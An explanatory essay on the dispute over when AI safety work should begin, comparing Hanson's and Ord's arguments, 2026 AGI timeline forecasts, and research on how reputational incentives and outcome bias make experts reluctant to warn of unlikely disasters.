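# How reputation and career incentives shape expert advice on when to start AI safety work

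## What is the dispute about when AI safety work should begin?

AI safety work is research and preparation meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on how to control such systems and developing the laws, institutions and trained people that a society would need to live with them. Experts have disagreed since at least the late 2000s about when most of this work should happen. Some would postpone most of it until the problem is closer or clearer, while others want to start now so that substantial work is under way before dangerous systems exist.

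When safety work should begin is a separate question from how fast AI should advance, although people say "delay" in both discussions. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing work on the most capable systems, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Such a pause would hold back AI but let safety research continue. An expert who calls safety research premature is asking for nearly the reverse, that the research wait while AI advances. Someone can also consistently want safety research today and oppose any pause.

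### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued at length for waiting in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. He made the case again in 2022 in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

Hanson told the interviewers that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and will at some point deserve a fair amount of effort. He objects to putting in that effort before anyone knows how the systems work, on what terms firms will buy them or where they will fit in the economy. People will know more later, and if they invest their money now instead of spending it on analysis, they will be able to pay for far more analysis in the future. Anyone who wants the work done early therefore has to show that AI is an exception, and that some chance to influence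 it will be gone by the time the problem is clear.

Hanson also doubts that early work would be of much use. Engineers planning a nuclear plant ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, do the same for pairs of failures, and change the design accordingly. Hanson doesn't object to this kind of foresight, even though most of the accidents they imagine never happen. But the engineers have a specific plan to work from, and he thinks people almost never do such analysis well from a sparse, abstract description of a system. As an example, he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He thinks it would have been absurd to found a field of nuclear conflict studies then, and that nobody should build a field until shortly before they need it.

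The example is less decisive than it sounds, because its force comes from a gap of nine centuries. It shows that preparation can come much too early, which nobody disputes. Hanson's own test is that the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time left until the field has work to do. Whether AI safety work fails that test depends on how much time is left.

Hanson's remaining argument concerns how much warning we would get. He calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large jumps, and how lumpy it is affects what a distant forecast means. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it will arrive in a single jump at an unpredictable moment, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, and he grants that such a chance next year would be reason enough to do something. If it will come from many small advances, the date may fall 10% earlier or later than expected, so it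 will not arrive next year. Small steps also mean that people can see problems while they are still minor. Carmakers can learn from crashes because each one is local and limited. Similarly, Hanson writes, a taxi firm would quickly notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to waiting passengers.

Hanson draws his evidence from the history of innovation, where most of the gain has come from small improvements. The performance of the best locomotive of each period rises fairly smoothly, and the most cited papers in any academic field account for a fairly small share of its citations. The citation evidence is weak support for a claim about AI because, as Hanson observes, the pattern is the same in every field, including mathematics, so it cannot show whether AI is unusual. Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw proof that a single big innovation, such as a better architecture,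 can make one system many times better than its rivals.

Hanson said that some people should always be asking whether the time for AI safety work has come, and that they can only judge this competently if they do a little of the work themselves. He thought a dozen people might be enough, and a hundred probably would be. He suggested a system for tracking AI's progress on a list of hard problems, to signal when to start building the field. He was less troubled by the number of researchers than by how much of all serious thinking about the future was devoted to AI risk. He also worried that early alarms would lead the public to ignore later ones.

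### The case for starting now

The oldest argument for starting early rejects the assumption that AI will advance in small steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a world of weak, slowly improving programs in which one system suddenly gains general abilities powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. People could do little about such a system once it appeared and could not predict when it would, so all the useful work would have to be done beforehand and should begin at once. Hanson accepts this reasoning but thinks the scenario is improbable. In his 2022 post, he said he was puzzled that many AI risk experts had disowned the extreme version yet still treated the work as a priority. He asked why early work on control is especially valuable if progress is not unusually lumpy.

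Some preparations take years, however smoothly AI advances. The philosopher Toby Ord identified which ones in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay about dangers on the scale of human extinction. He first concedes Hanson's first point, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

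Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. One is what Ord calls course setting, which means finding out whether a whole effort is heading in the wrong direction. The sooner this happens, the more a correction is worth. Another is training, because a person who learns a skill early has longer to use it, just as an organisation that becomes more efficient early has longer to benefit. A third is building a movement. A fund can earn a few percent a year above inflation, but a movement whose recruits go on to recruit others can grow by double-digit percentages until it has reached everyone who is easily interested. Ord estimated that one early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred hours of work later.

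Ord also suggested, with less confidence, that serial depth could be a reason to start early. If a safety problem needs a long chain of discoveries, each resting on the one before, then a large staff hired at the last minute cannot make up for lost years, just as builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord did not know how long such chains are. The business examples he had found ran to a couple of years at most, which would justify a modest head start but not one of decades.

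Ord and Hanson were closer on technical research in 2014 than their labels suggest. Based on a survey of 174 experts, Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He advised devoting the next decade mainly to course setting, training and growth, with most research on specific risks to follow. He allowed for some early research where it would show whether the risk was credible, or earn the subject enough academic respect to attract other scientists. He and Hanson disagree mainly about when to build a field. Hanson would wait until just before the field has problems to solve, while Ord would start early because growth compounds.

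After writing the essay, Ord added a stronger reason for early technical work, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nobody knows when the danger will come, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, and the number of researchers is likely to rise every year. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, and one more would have made a large difference. If it comes late, thousands may have worked on it, and one more would have made little difference. A sensible planner therefore gives the early case more weight than its probability alone would suggest. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project, one reader objected that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves harder ones for later researchers, so the advantage cancels out. That would be right if the later researchers always arrived in time, but they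 do not if the danger comes early.

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that nobody can wait for the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive to clear, because it probably won't clear until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be left. He compares a government that picks the forecast it likes best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He also lists work that takes years to produce results: foundational research, doctorates, training students and founding a field. When Allan Dafoe told him about "AI governance" some ten years earlier, Ord didn't know what the phrase meant; the field now has hundreds of practitioners. A long lead time does not rule such projects out. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a project that needs five years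 loses about a fifth of its expected value to the risk of coming too late.

### Where the disagreement stands in 2026

Much of the dispute depends on how long there is to prepare. In 2019 Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Few of the forecasts that people now cite are close to that long.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, together with forecasters with strong track records. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, predicts far faster AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give the project's newest figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026). AI Impacts has surveyed researchers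 who publish at the main AI conferences. The latest round dates from December 2024 and is described in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, interview with Hanson, 2019 | Human-level AI | At least a century away |
| Portfolio, on the survey of December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
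| Portfolio, same survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
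| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

These forecasts are of different events. The panel's definition is demanding, requiring a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even so, the median expert gives an 80% chance of this happening before 2100, about two decades before Hanson's century would end. The panel may also be slow to adjust its forecasts. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model measured on 8 May, while the survey was still open, had already reached 3.1 hours.

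The AI Futures forecast needs more caution. It relies most on an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of AI Futures' own model had put the chance of such a speed-up at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues also say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

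The AI Futures Project has changed its dates before. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows a similar pattern among other forecasters, who moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025 and earlier ones again in early 2026.

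One of Hanson's complaints about such numbers still stands. He told AI Impacts that researchers gave much later dates when asked about jobs than when asked what computers would be able to do, though the two dates should be similar, and he concluded that people are overconfident about anything distant and abstract. In the newest survey the gap between the two questions is 56 years, and the researchers who ran it cannot fully explain it. No single date should carry much weight, but choosing between waiting and starting now does not require one. The panel's median expert gives a one-in-four chance of general AI by 2039, on the condition that it arrives this century. If a research field takes about ten years to grow, as AI governance did, that chance is enough to pass Hanson's own test for beginning.

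The meanings of "short timelines" and "long timelines" have changed as forecasts have changed. Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, recalls that "short timelines" used to mean 10 to 20 years, and that people who held them argued for starting safety work at once because preparation is slow. "Long timelines" meant no sign of general AI for 30 years or more, which implied that safety work was premature. Many people now said to have long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, a forecast that was once used to argue for starting immediately.

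AI safety work has already begun. The large AI companies do safety research and have written safety frameworks, and researchers have working systems to examine. Hanson's demand for concrete designs therefore has less force than it did, though it still has some, since the systems people fear most may differ from those now on sale. The open question is which precautions to take before anyone has shown that serious harm would follow without them. A draft bill in the US Congress, described in Transformer, would require the leading developers to hire outside auditors to judge whether their protections against catastrophe are adequate. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord calls for an immediate ban on AI systems whose step-by-step reasoning humans cannot monitor, even though he thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away. Lifland and colleagues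 go furthest and ask for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is a call to slow AI development as well as a judgment about its dangers.

Each of these measures has definite drawbacks today and uncertain benefits, and people still weigh the two differently because of the old disagreement. Waiting for clear signs of trouble before acting is reasonable for someone who expects, as Hanson does, that the signs will come in time, but not for someone who expects, as Ord does, that they will come too late.

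An expert's advice on when to start AI safety work may depend on what is safe to say as well as on the evidence, because a profession may punish false alarms and missed warnings unequally. Experts whose colleagues look down on alarm may feel pressure to say it is too early, while those who stand to gain money or status by raising the alarm may feel pressure to say work should start now.

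## What does an expert stand to lose by being wrong in each direction?

Suppose a country can spend $10 billion now on a precaution that would completely prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion, but nobody knows whether the disaster is coming. If acting costs c and prevents a loss of L, and the disaster has probability p, the country gains on average by acting whenever p × L is greater than c, or equivalently when p exceeds c/L. That ratio, 1% in this case, is the country's action threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which someone should recommend acting. This hypothetical example shows how incentives can distort advice, but finding out how much real experts fear blame takes surveys and experiments.

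Now imagine an expert who advises the country and, for the moment, cares only about reputation. There are four possible results.

| Advice | The disaster was coming | The disaster was not coming |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Correct warning: gains g | False alarm: loses f |
| Stay calm | Missed warning: loses m | Correct calm: gains h |

On average, advising action pays pg − (1 − p)f and advising calm pays (1 − p)h − pm. The expert does better by advising action when

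p > (f + h) / (f + h + g + m).

This formula includes neither c nor L, so the expert will give the country the advice it needs only if colleagues, employers and the press happen to praise and blame experts in the right proportions.

Suppose f + h is 3 and g + m is 7, in arbitrary units of standing. The expert's threshold is then 3/10, or 30%. An expert who puts the chance of disaster at 10% will advise calm, although the country's expected loss is $100 billion, ten times the price of preventing the disaster. This happens even though the expert's standing depends more than twice as much on being right when disaster comes as on being right when it doesn't. It would have to depend 99 times as much for the expert's threshold to match the country's, because missing the disaster costs the country a net $990 billion and a needless precaution costs it $10 billion.

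The bias can also lead experts to recommend spending too much. If f + h is 1 and g + m is 199, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. An expert who estimates the risk at 0.7% will then tell the country to spend $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $7 billion.

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how institutions can swing between too few warnings and too many. Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to predict the attacks of September 2001, and later for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency criticized for a missed warning may lower its threshold, issue false alarms, become known for them, and raise the threshold again. These changes do not make it better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones. Tetlock and Mellers imagine two equally skilled forecasters. One accepts many misses to avoid a single false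 alarm, and the other accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, so they would give different advice on the same evidence. Similarly, two experts who disagree about whether to start AI safety work now may still agree about how likely the harm is.

The country's threshold is also debatable. In these terms, Hanson's case for waiting is that later work would prevent nearly as much of the loss. If starting now prevents only an extra tenth of the loss, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If it prevents only an extra thirtieth, the threshold is 30%. An expert who advises calm at a 20% risk may be protecting a reputation or may agree with Hanson, and the advice alone is not enough to tell which.

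### What sets the penalties

In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich model an adviser who can either propose a risky project or recommend playing safe. A failed project goes on the adviser's record, but if the adviser passes up a good one, nobody sees what the organisation lost. Nobody in the model, including the adviser, knows how able the adviser is, and outsiders judge by results. Playing safe gives them no new evidence of ability, so the adviser's reputation doesn't change.

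The three economists prove that an adviser who is only just confident enough to propose a project can expect to lose standing by doing so. Outsiders know that people who propose projects are fairly confident on average, and they judge each success or failure against that average, but the least confident proposer succeeds less often than the rest. In one example that fits the economists' equations, outsiders start by giving the adviser a 50% chance of being able, raise this to 56% after a success and cut it to 40% after a failure. If the project has an even chance of working, the adviser can expect to end at 48%, while staying silent would have kept the 50%. This adviser wants what the organisation wants and has no special dislike of risk. Career concerns, the economics term for choosing what to say or do because of how it will affect others' view of one's ability, are enough to hold the proposal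 back.

The comparison with warnings about AI holds only partly. An expert who calls for work to start now makes a proposal that may look foolish later, while one who keeps quiet leaves no record. But a disaster is much easier to see than the benefits of a project nobody proposed, and an expert who had publicly called the danger remote would also be on record. After a disaster, experts who had stayed silent would therefore probably be penalized less than those who had offered public reassurance. The result also depends on advisers not knowing their own ability. When they do know it, as in a 2015 paper by Chen that Lukyanov and colleagues cite, the bias can reverse and produce too many risky projects.

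Blame for a missed warning also shrinks when many people share it. If most of a field failed to foresee a disaster, none of its members looks much worse than the others, whereas an expert who raised a false alarm alone takes all the blame for it. Suppose the 3 in the first example consists of f = 2 and h = 1, and the 7 consists of g = 3 and m = 4. If sharing the blame cuts m from 4 to 1, the threshold rises from 30% to 43%. Experts can also share the blame for a false alarm, for instance by signing a joint letter, which lowers f and the threshold. Both effects give experts a reason to repeat what their colleagues say, which economists call herding.

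Experts can also lose credit for a warning because people heeded it. If the precaution prevents the harm, the world may look exactly as it would have if there had never been any danger, and the expert loses f for an apparent false alarm instead of gaining g for a correct warning. If this always happened in the example, the threshold would rise to 60%, and the expert would stay quiet about any disaster that seemed less likely than that. The problem is milder when the precaution also produces evidence of the danger. A test that finds a dangerous fault in an AI system before its release proves that the fault was there, but training researchers or passing a law that deters reckless companies seldom produces such clear proof.

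After extinction, nobody is left to praise the experts who warned or to blame those who did not, so g and m both fall to zero. An expert still loses f for a false alarm and gains h for correct calm, which makes the threshold 3/3, or 100%. An expert moved only by reputation would therefore never warn of extinction, however likely it was. As long as anyone is alive to judge, the people who dismissed the danger will look right and those who warned will not, whichever side had the better evidence.

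Reputation disciplines experts by trial and error, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public judges risks, points out that we can't safely learn about novel risks that way. The essay advises people to listen to those with relevant training or experience, and to treat it as a danger sign if they start to disrespect a messenger because they dislike the message. In the model, this would lower f. Lowering f matters most for extinction, where nobody can raise m. The alternative is to reward experts when they warn, before anyone knows whether they are right, but that would also reward bad warnings.

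People who expect AI to advance gradually believe smaller accidents will come first. If they are right, the conclusion is weaker, because many people would survive to hold an expert who had dismissed the danger to account.

### Why claims about timing are hard to refute

So far the example has assumed that everyone eventually finds out who was right. This is seldom easy with claims about when to start work, because "it is too early" and "we must start now" do not include a date by which they can be judged wrong. Someone who wants to start now because preparation takes decades has not predicted a disaster this decade, but listeners may still call the warning a false alarm if none happens by then.

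The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years asking experts to forecast political and economic events and then checking what happened. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* puts the total at 28,000 predictions and quotes Louis Menand, who wrote in a review of the book that experts who get it wrong insist they were "just off on timing".

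LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences that experts gave when their forecasts failed. Experts said that the test was logically flawed, that an improbable shock had intervened, that they had been unlucky, or that nobody can predict the future. They also said that the forecast almost came true, that it was right but at the wrong time, or that it was the right mistake to make given the stakes, and these three defences are especially convenient in a dispute about timing.

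Experts on both sides of the AI dispute can excuse a wrong judgment as an error of timing. Those who called safety work urgent many years ago can say that the danger is merely late, and those who called it premature can say, after a disaster, that the danger arrived sooner than any reasonable person expected.

The "right mistake" defence deserves more respect, because it is sometimes true. An expert who served the country well in the opening example would warn of every risk above 1%, and many of those risks would never materialise. Tetlock tested the defence by adjusting the scores to help experts who said they had erred on the side of safety, but according to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, this did not close the gap between the worse and better forecasters. The worse forecasters were mostly what Tetlock calls hedgehogs, people who apply one big idea to everything, while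 the better ones were foxes, who piece together many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily.

Collins writes that many experts wanted credit for near misses, but almost none offered it to their rivals. LeCompte reports that after a correct forecast, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 80% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, but after a wrong one by only 19%. For foxes the figures were 60% and 59%. Fear for their public standing cannot fully explain these patterns, since the experts were answering a survey and faced no public shaming. People seem to make excuses to themselves as well as to others.

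Even an expert who warns of disaster with an exact number is hard to judge. If the expert puts the risk at 2% a year, that estimate implies about an 82% chance (0.98^10) that nothing happens in ten years. The chance that a disaster has occurred does not pass one half until the 35th year, which is most of a working life.

Ten quiet years should therefore do little damage to the warner's credibility. Suppose an observer thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1% a year. The chance of a quiet decade is 82% if the risk is 2% and 99% if it is 0.1%. After such a decade, the observer should lower the probability that the warner's 2% was right from 50% to about 45%. If the warner had said 20% a year instead, that probability should have fallen to about 10%.

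Audiences seldom do this arithmetic. Tetlock and Mellers describe outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what was known at the time. An audience with this habit will blame the person who said 2% and the person who said 20% equally for a false alarm. The person who said 2% can anticipate this. A yearly risk of 2% adds up to 18% over ten years, far above the country's threshold of 1% but below the 30% at which the expert in the first example would speak.

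More precise statements would let audiences judge experts more fairly, but they also put the expert at risk. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, models an expert who can tell someone whether to act and also state when acting is wise. The stated condition is a reliable guide only if the expert is competent, so it gives the listener a way to test the expert's competence. In the model, the expert keeps the advice simple when a fall in reputation would hurt much more than an equal rise would help. An expert who says "it is too early" avoids the kind of test that "start when AI systems can do a month of a researcher's work unaided" would invite. Hanson took the risk when he put human-level AI at least a century away and named the evidence that would change his mind.

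### Do experts care only about reputation?

Experts also care about the truth and about staying alive, and an AI disaster would harm them along with everyone else. The usual reply is that an expert who speaks out bears all the harm to their own standing but rarely changes what a government or a research field does, and so usually makes no difference to the danger.

Suppose the expert counts the trillion-dollar loss as equal to losing 10,000 units of standing and the $10 billion cost, in proportion, as equal to losing 100. Let d be the chance that this expert's advice decides whether the country acts. With the original reputational losses of 3 and 7 units, the expert's threshold becomes (3 + 100d) / (10 + 10,000d).

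| Chance that the advice decides the matter | Expert's threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.3% |

The reply is right about an expert with no influence, but it is much weaker for one with a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the matter. The threshold also depends on how much the expert cares about the loss. An expert who values it at a million units of standing, with the cost again in proportion, has a threshold of 1.3% even with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the matter. It is reasonable to care that much about a disaster that would kill everyone, so having little influence is a weaker excuse for silence than it first appears.

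An expert who hates to mislead others will feel uncomfortable doing so even if nobody acts on the advice. But honesty discourages lies more than it discourages silence or vagueness. An expert who puts the risk at 5% can truthfully say that disaster is unlikely and stop there.

Tetlock told Edge, an online magazine, that in virtually all high-stakes policy debates, people care less about accuracy than about other goals, such as defending their past positions and promoting themselves. This is his impression of policy debates in general, and AI researchers may behave better or worse.

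The reply fails most clearly for very influential experts. A minister's trusted adviser, the chief scientist of a large AI company, or the only person to have seen an alarming test result may have a much better than 1 in 100 chance of changing what happens. They may also have more to lose. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) derive a threshold of the same form as the one above, but with h and m equal to zero because safe advice leaves reputation unchanged in their model. They show that experts with higher standing need stronger evidence before recommending a risky course, provided that the loss from failure grows with standing and the reward for success does not grow enough to offset it.

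*Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) gives one reason why failure might hurt prominent experts more. People put more effort into carrying out advice from someone they trust, so if it still fails, they have less reason to blame poor execution and more reason to blame the adviser. These are mathematical results, which the two economists offer as predictions to test. The first of their papers also includes cases where the pattern reverses.

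Whether influence makes an expert more or less willing to warn depends on the sizes of these effects. Suppose fame raises f + h tenfold, from 3 to 30, and leaves g + m at 7. An expert with a 1 in 10 chance of deciding the matter would warn once the probability of disaster passed about 4%, still far below the 30% threshold of an unknown colleague with no influence. A famous scientist whom governments ignore would have the same 30 at stake but no chance of changing the outcome, so would stay quiet until the probability passed 81%.

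## Do people hold back warnings for fear of looking alarmist?

The most direct evidence that people hold back warnings for fear of looking alarmist comes from *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. People said they would be less willing to warn of an unlikely disaster under their own names than anonymously. AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than for warning of a likely but milder harm. The differences were modest, though, and the situations were hypothetical.

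The paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Caviola still lists it as a preprint on a publication list that includes papers from 2026. No other team appears to have published a replication. The researchers have released their data, materials and preregistrations (study plans filed before data collection) so others can check them.

### Would people warn under their own names?

Caviola and colleagues asked 397 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. The virus would kill millions of people and do billions of dollars of damage. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm, but the money would be wasted if the virus never came. The researchers told half the participants that a warning would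 make their identity public and the other half that they would remain anonymous. They told both groups that decision makers would take the warning seriously.

On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Worry about being blamed for warning averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

The warning was well worth giving. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance of it means 100,000 expected deaths, and the vaccine costs $100,000 per expected death. American regulators usually think it worth spending far more than that to prevent a death.

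People also neglect unlikely dangers for reasons unrelated to reputation. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on such risks, notes that homeowners in flood-prone areas often avoid buying insurance, although nobody would think less of them for having it. But such neglect cannot easily explain the virus result. Both groups heard the same 5% figure, so neglect should have lowered their willingness by about the same amount, and the difference between them came from something about being identified.

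People may be less willing to warn publicly for reasons other than the fear of being wrong. Someone who warns the public under their own name may have to deal with reporters, hostile messages and political arguments whether or not the virus comes. Most of the willingness to warn also remained, since the public group's average was still above the middle of the scale. The study is good evidence that exposure discourages warnings, but weaker evidence that it silences many people.

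### Does it matter how unlikely the danger is?

If people who warn of a danger mainly fear being wrong, they should want anonymity more when the danger is unlikely, because their warning is then more likely to look wrong. To test this, the researchers asked 539 Americans to imagine they were about to warn society of a terrible storm that might strike within three months. Some read that the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were almost the same (1 million and 990,000). The warning would carry the participant's name unless they paid a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous.

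The researchers made similar comparisons with elected local policymakers in the United States and with AI researchers. The table gives the average ratings.

| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely but very severe | Likely but less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| The same 539 | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 498 local policymakers | Preference for signing a warning (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
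| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

The policymakers imagined that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They would alert the public in a newspaper article and could choose whether to sign it. Caviola and colleagues concluded that policymakers favoured anonymity more for the unlikely loss. The averages fit that conclusion only if higher scores mean a stronger preference for signing, so both averages are close to the signed end of the scale. Politicians often benefit from having their names in the newspaper, so their preferences may be a poor guide to those of scientists.

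All these comparisons kept the expected harm equal, so the unlikely storm was also a hundred times deadlier than the likely one. Participants may have feared blame because the storm probably wouldn't come, or because a toll of 100 million deaths, far above that of any storm on record, sounds absurd. Researchers would have to vary probability and severity separately to find out which matters more.

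The team also ran the storm study in Mandarin with 381 Chinese participants, who were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity and more worried about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that a more collectivist culture may make people care more about what others think, but say this needs more research. The Chinese participants were also keener than the Americans to hide their names when the storm was 99% likely. A warning then had only a 1% chance of being a false alarm, so fear of looking alarmist cannot explain much of that difference.

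People who report real dangers can fear blame too. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, 24 field epidemiologists, or 43% of those surveyed, agreed that fear of punishment or blame for reporting had a high impact on whether outbreaks were reported. Some respondents said that lower-level officials might be blamed for failing to prevent the outbreak. The finding is valuable because it comes from working professionals rather than people imagining a job, but their fear is partly of being blamed for a real outbreak, which differs from the fear of looking alarmist.

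### What do AI researchers worry about?

Caviola and colleagues asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society and the government over the next five years about risks from advanced AI, such as job losses, suffering in AI systems and catastrophic events. One kind of risk was unlikely but severe, and the other was likely but moderately severe. The researchers worried more about criticism for warning of the unlikely risk than the likely one, by 0.60 of a point. A belief that the unlikely risk mattered less should not explain this difference, because they were asked to treat both as equally important to prepare for.

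This evidence is the closest to the dispute about AI safety work, but it measures worry, and worried people sometimes speak anyway. In the virus study, going public raised worry by 1.22 points but lowered willingness to warn by only 0.69. Nobody has shown how many AI researchers have withheld a warning, and it would be hard to find out because withheld warnings are rarely recorded.

Advising a funder on when to pay for research may also attract less criticism than warning the public, because an expert can recommend training safety researchers now without predicting a catastrophe. Much funding advice is also confidential. A scientist who anonymously reviews a grant proposal and calls it premature cannot be protecting a public reputation, although one who says the same on a committee may care what the other members think.

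Caviola and colleagues explain that people fear looking foolish later if the danger fails to appear. AI researchers may instead expect criticism as soon as they speak, before anyone knows whether their predictions will come true. Price and Connelly quote an editorial in which the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and described talk of existential risk as fearmongering.

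*Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), which draws lessons from the dispute over cold fusion, uses the term "reputation trap" for cases where concern for reputation stops scientists listening to mavericks with improbable claims. Someone who fears this trap would hesitate to give a warning even if nobody ever checked the prediction. This fear also calls for a different remedy than the fear of raising a false alarm. Saying clearly that a risk is only 5% likely may protect an expert when nothing happens, but it won't help much with colleagues who think the whole subject is disreputable.

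### Are people right to expect blame?

Experts who raise a false alarm can expect blame from people with outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this bias in 1988 with medical decisions and gambles. Participants knew everything the decision maker knew, yet rated the same decision as worse when it turned out badly.

Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* helps explain why this happens. In ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, they compared reactions to harmful and neutral outcomes. When harm had occurred, participants thought in retrospect that it had been more probable, so they judged the person responsible more negligent. The outcome changed their view of what that person should have known.

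Caviola and colleagues found the same bias in judgments of warnings. People considered a decision to warn less justifiable when the danger had not appeared than when it had. Judges and lawyers did too, even though their work often requires them to decide whether someone acted reasonably on the information available at the time. Experts therefore have reason to fear blame for a false alarm.

But outcome bias also works against experts who stay silent. After a disaster, observers tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, and they judge more harshly anyone who knew of the risk and said nothing. The bias still favours silence about unlikely dangers, because they usually don't happen. If the risk of a disaster is 5%, an expert who warns of it could be blamed for a false alarm 95 times in 100, while an expert who stays quiet could be blamed for their silence only 5 times in 100. If the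 blame is equally severe, the expert who warns can expect 19 times as much of it.

Staying quiet can therefore be a sensible way to protect a reputation even when it is bad for society. Charles Dorison's reputational rationality theory (2023) deals with such choices, in which a decision that falls short of the usual standards of rational choice may still benefit the person who makes it because observers think better of them.

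Professional forecasters describe similar pressures in interviews for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024). One said that a poor forecast "can make you look incompetent", and that explaining the uncertainty honestly to an unhappy boss can put a forecaster's reputation and job at risk. Another worried that wrong forecasts of a hazard's effects would damage public trust. But they were talking about errors in general, and fearing every kind of error gives a forecaster no special reason to stay quiet about disasters.

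### What makes people more willing to warn?

People in Caviola and colleagues' studies were much more willing to warn of an unlikely, large-scale danger if others had already done so. The researchers' explanation is that nobody then has to take all the blame for a false alarm. Earlier warnings can also persuade people that the danger is real, which would make them more willing to speak up even if they didn't care about blame.

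The team then used a simulation to show how one warning can set off others. Experts who think the danger is very likely, or who care least about their reputations, speak first. This makes it safer for the next most willing expert to speak, and so on. As a simple example, suppose that one of ten experts will speak even if nobody else has, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up warning, but if the first stays silent, nobody warns, even though the other nine hold the same beliefs as before.

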